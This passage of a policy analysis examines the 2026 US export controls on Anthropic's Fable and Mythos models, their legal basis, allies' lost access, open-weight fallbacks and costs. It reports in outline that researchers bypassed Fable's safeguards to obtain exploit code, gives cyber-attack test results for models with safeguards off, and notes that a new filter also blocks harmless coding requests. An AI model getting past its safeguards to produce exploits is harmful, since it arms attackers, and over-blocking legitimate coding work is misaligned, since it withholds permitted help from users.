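- **26 June:** Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos. Anthropic restored Mythos for a group of American organisations, but Fable stayed off.
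- **30 June:** Commerce lifted the controls on both models.
- **1 July:** Fable returned worldwide.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

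Anthropic thought the danger was minor. It later tested other models on the same tasks and found that all of them, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the exploit code. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but if it is right, the order kept very little from attackers.

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It also added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, so a dispute in Washington has left programmers in Chile with a slightly more restrictive product.

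### Is using a model an export?

Export controls normally apply to goods a company ships or technical information it hands over. The United States had used them on AI chips, and the Biden administration wrote a rule covering model weights, but the next administration dropped it. A customer of Fable receives only answers sent over the internet, not chips or weights.

Mayer Brown considers it new for Commerce to treat a model itself as controlled technology and to treat access to one as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that using cloud software from abroad was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law did not cover it.

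Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judges the legal basis plausible but unsettled, because it depends on what exactly the government controls:

- **The weights** fit the law best, but a control on them would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees.
- **Some answers** might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build tools for a cyberattack.
- **All use of the model** is much harder to justify, because it includes a hospital's request to summarise a patient's record.

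Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. Letting a foreigner in the United States use a technology counts as an export only if the company "releases" it, and Fable's users never see its weights or source code. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on Fable's answers, a method called distillation. But under the same rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

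Commerce also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which is a weak basis for a ban on Canadians. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the order a week later, which gave the court less reason to settle the question.

The ban may have singled out foreigners only because export law does, not because Washington was targeting Europe. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis argues that the government wanted the models withdrawn for everyone and reportedly asked Anthropic to do this voluntarily. Export law gave the government the quickest legal way to stop a company from serving customers.

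That explanation of the motive is convincing, but it should do little to reassure other countries. If export law is the quickest way to act in an emergency, foreigners will lose access first whatever officials intend, at least once developers can check users' nationality.

### How one letter became a rule for every country

A regulator in London or Santiago has little power over a Californian developer, and even the European Commission can remove a model only from the EU market. The US Commerce Department removed two models from every market within hours by sending a letter to one American company, and it did not consult US allies first.

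Customers who used the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the order bound the company that supplied the models. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but this gave Britain no say in the shutdown. The British government asked for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

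Americans also lost access to the models, although export law gave the Commerce Department no clear power over domestic use. The order therefore had a wider effect than its terms required, much as an EU rule does when a developer cannot sell a separate European version.

### What customers and allies lost

Legion said that Fable was essential to its software for lawyers and that every day without it threatened the company's survival. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in Britain, the MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses whose work stopped mid-task.

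But Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few hospitals could have come to depend on it, and customers could return to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that stayed available throughout. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points to a particular risk for companies whose software automatically switches to the newest model. An order covering every Anthropic model, or a model that hospitals had used for a year, would have done far more damage.

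The loss of Mythos was probably more serious, because no other model on sale was as good at finding weaknesses in software. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking the US government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Christakis notes that the order shut out a French expert defending a power grid but did not apply to an American criminal.

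Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in France five days after the order. Newsday (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron called the order "strictly nationalist" but welcomed the recognition that such models could be dangerous. He explored ways to give allies access through trusted partners. The European Commission had been about to join Pax Silica, Washington's alliance on chip supply chains, when Europeans lost access along with everyone else. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes the Commission's spokesman challenging anyone to find a more trusted partner than Europe.

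Allies can also lose access when no order is in force. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. It reportedly did not let Britain's AI Security Institute test the model beforehand, although it gave access to similar American organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This would not have disrupted a hospital's work, but Britain lost the early warning that its testing is meant to provide.

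### Open-weight models as a fallback

A country that loses access to an American model can switch to an open-weight one, and the best of these are not far behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated the gap from benchmark scores on 3 December. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. If the hospital in Santiago had to switch to Kimi in December, its tool would be roughly as good as the best one it could have bought in September.

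The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The joint British and American test of an earlier model, Kimi K3, shows what such a gap can mean in practice. The testers asked models to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and to break into a simulated company network. Woodward and Rogoyski give the results:

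| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited far enough to run the attacker's own code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on the network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the whole attack | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get a filtered version that may refuse some of the same work, so the practical gap is probably smaller for a bank than for an organisation with access to Mythos.

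Even a few months matter when models improve this quickly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one 18 months earlier. At a steady rate of improvement, the advantage of the newest model over one that is six and a half months behind would be:

6^(6.5/18) ≈ 1.9

The newest model would complete almost twice as many steps. In the Kimi K3 test, the leading models got about 1.7 times as far through the network.

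Defenders who fall back on an open-weight model would face criminals who had downloaded the same one. A ban on foreign customers might not keep attackers away from closed models either, since Anthropic caught state-backed hackers using one of its models in 2025.

People disagree about how much a weaker model matters in everyday work. Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* describes Opus 4.8 as painful to use after Fable, even for tasks where it had seemed good enough before. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor quoted by Nolan, doubts that a difference of a few percentage points would justify an expensive race to catch up. A hospital could measure the difference for summarising patients' records by running a weaker and a stronger model on the same records and counting the errors.

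### Control over open-weight models

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and Beijing could restrict future releases. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest it might do so if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Compliance Week argues that, to restrict releases, China would need to add very little to rules it published in 2023. Copies already downloaded would keep working but fall further behind closed models. If closed models kept improving at the same pace, a copy three months behind in December 2026 would be about 15 months behind a year later.

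The US government might also restrict these models. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, alleges that Moonshot used Anthropic's models to train Kimi K3 and trained it on chips that American law barred the company from having. In July there were reports that Washington was considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. If it stopped American cloud companies from hosting them, a Chilean hospital that rented computing power from one of those companies would lose its fallback as well.

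Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store copies of the weights, own enough hardware to run them, and regularly practise switching to them. A ministry could also keep a copy of Mistral's Large 4, which comes from neither the United States nor China.

### Protections against three threats

A country could lose access to a foreign model because of a government order, but also because the developer raises its prices or goes out of business. A protection against one of these threats may be useless against another.

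| Protection | Order from the host government | Price rise | Supplier's failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign developer's closed model in a domestic data centre | Weak, because the developer must still obey | None | Weak, because the service needs the developer's support |
| Open-weight model on domestic machines | Strong for copies already downloaded | Strong, once the state has bought the machines | Strong, but updates may stop |
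| Contract guarantee | Weak, because the order overrides it | Strong until the contract ends | Weak, unless the customer can obtain the weights |
| National model | Strong, apart from imported chips | Strong, but taxpayers bear the cost | Depends on the domestic developer |

**An order from the host government.** *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, concludes that hosting American services in France might help in negotiations but would not prevent a cut-off. Contracts offer little more protection. Legion's complaint says it had a contractual right to use Fable, but it still lost access (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026).

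Buying from a second American developer would have helped in June, because the order named only Anthropic. But on 26 June another developer released its next models only to a small group of partners, at the US government's request. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend using at least two suppliers, preferably under different governments, with an open-weight model as a fallback.

**A price rise.** The French council warns that developers have sold access to their best models at heavily subsidised prices, and expects this to change as OpenAI and Anthropic go public. Cheaper models limit how much a developer can charge. Gordon (2026) reports that a million tokens of output cost $50 from Fable and $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro. If Chile's hospitals produced four million summaries a month at 500 tokens each, they would need two billion tokens:

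Fable: 2,000 × $50 = $100,000 a month

DeepSeek: 2,000 × $3.48 ≈ $7,000 a month

These figures leave out the cost of reading the records. If Anthropic doubled its price, the hospitals could pay another $100,000 a month or switch to the cheaper model, if they had already checked that it was accurate enough. Software that can change models is more useful against a price increase than a national model is.

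**A supplier's failure.** Woodward and Rogoyski consider the leading developers financially fragile, because they borrow far more than they earn and depend on investors' confidence. They expect another company would buy a failing developer, so its models would probably survive, but perhaps with higher prices and slower improvement. A national model has a similar problem, because every new version needs more public money.

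Running an open-weight model on domestic machines is the best overall protection of the four, but it leaves a country some months behind in cyber defence.

### How likely is a long cut-off?

The strongest evidence against expensive protections is that Fable came back within three weeks. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they have good reason to oppose a long ban. Macron warned that these companies could lose value if access could disappear at any moment. A ban that is too strict would also help their competitors. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* lists earlier American controls that encouraged buyers to look elsewhere, including those on night-vision equipment and commercial satellites.

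These pressures probably make a long, general cut-off unlikely. But they did not prevent the June order, and allies had no part in setting the terms on which it ended. The French council also cites an open-ended cut-off. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has been under American sanctions since 2025 and can no longer use American digital services.

The length of a cut-off largely determines how much protection is worth buying. Suppose losing its best model costs Chile's health service $100,000 a day, and an interruption of 19 days, like the one in June, happens once every five years. The average cost would be:

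19 × $100,000 ÷ 5 = $380,000 a year

The equipment to run one copy of Kimi K3 would cost $2 million to $3 million, or $400,000 to $600,000 a year over five years, before power and staff. On these invented figures, it would not pay for itself as a pure reserve, though it might if hospitals also used it every day. A year-long cut-off would cost far more on average, even if it happened only once every 20 years:

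365 × $100,000 ÷ 20 ≈ $1.8 million a year

The case for large investments therefore depends on rare, long cut-offs, and one short episode says very little about how likely those are.

Governments may pay for protection even if the United States never issues such an order again. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built Galileo despite being a US ally for decades, Russia revived its own system, and China built another. The three systems cost tens of billions of dollars in total.
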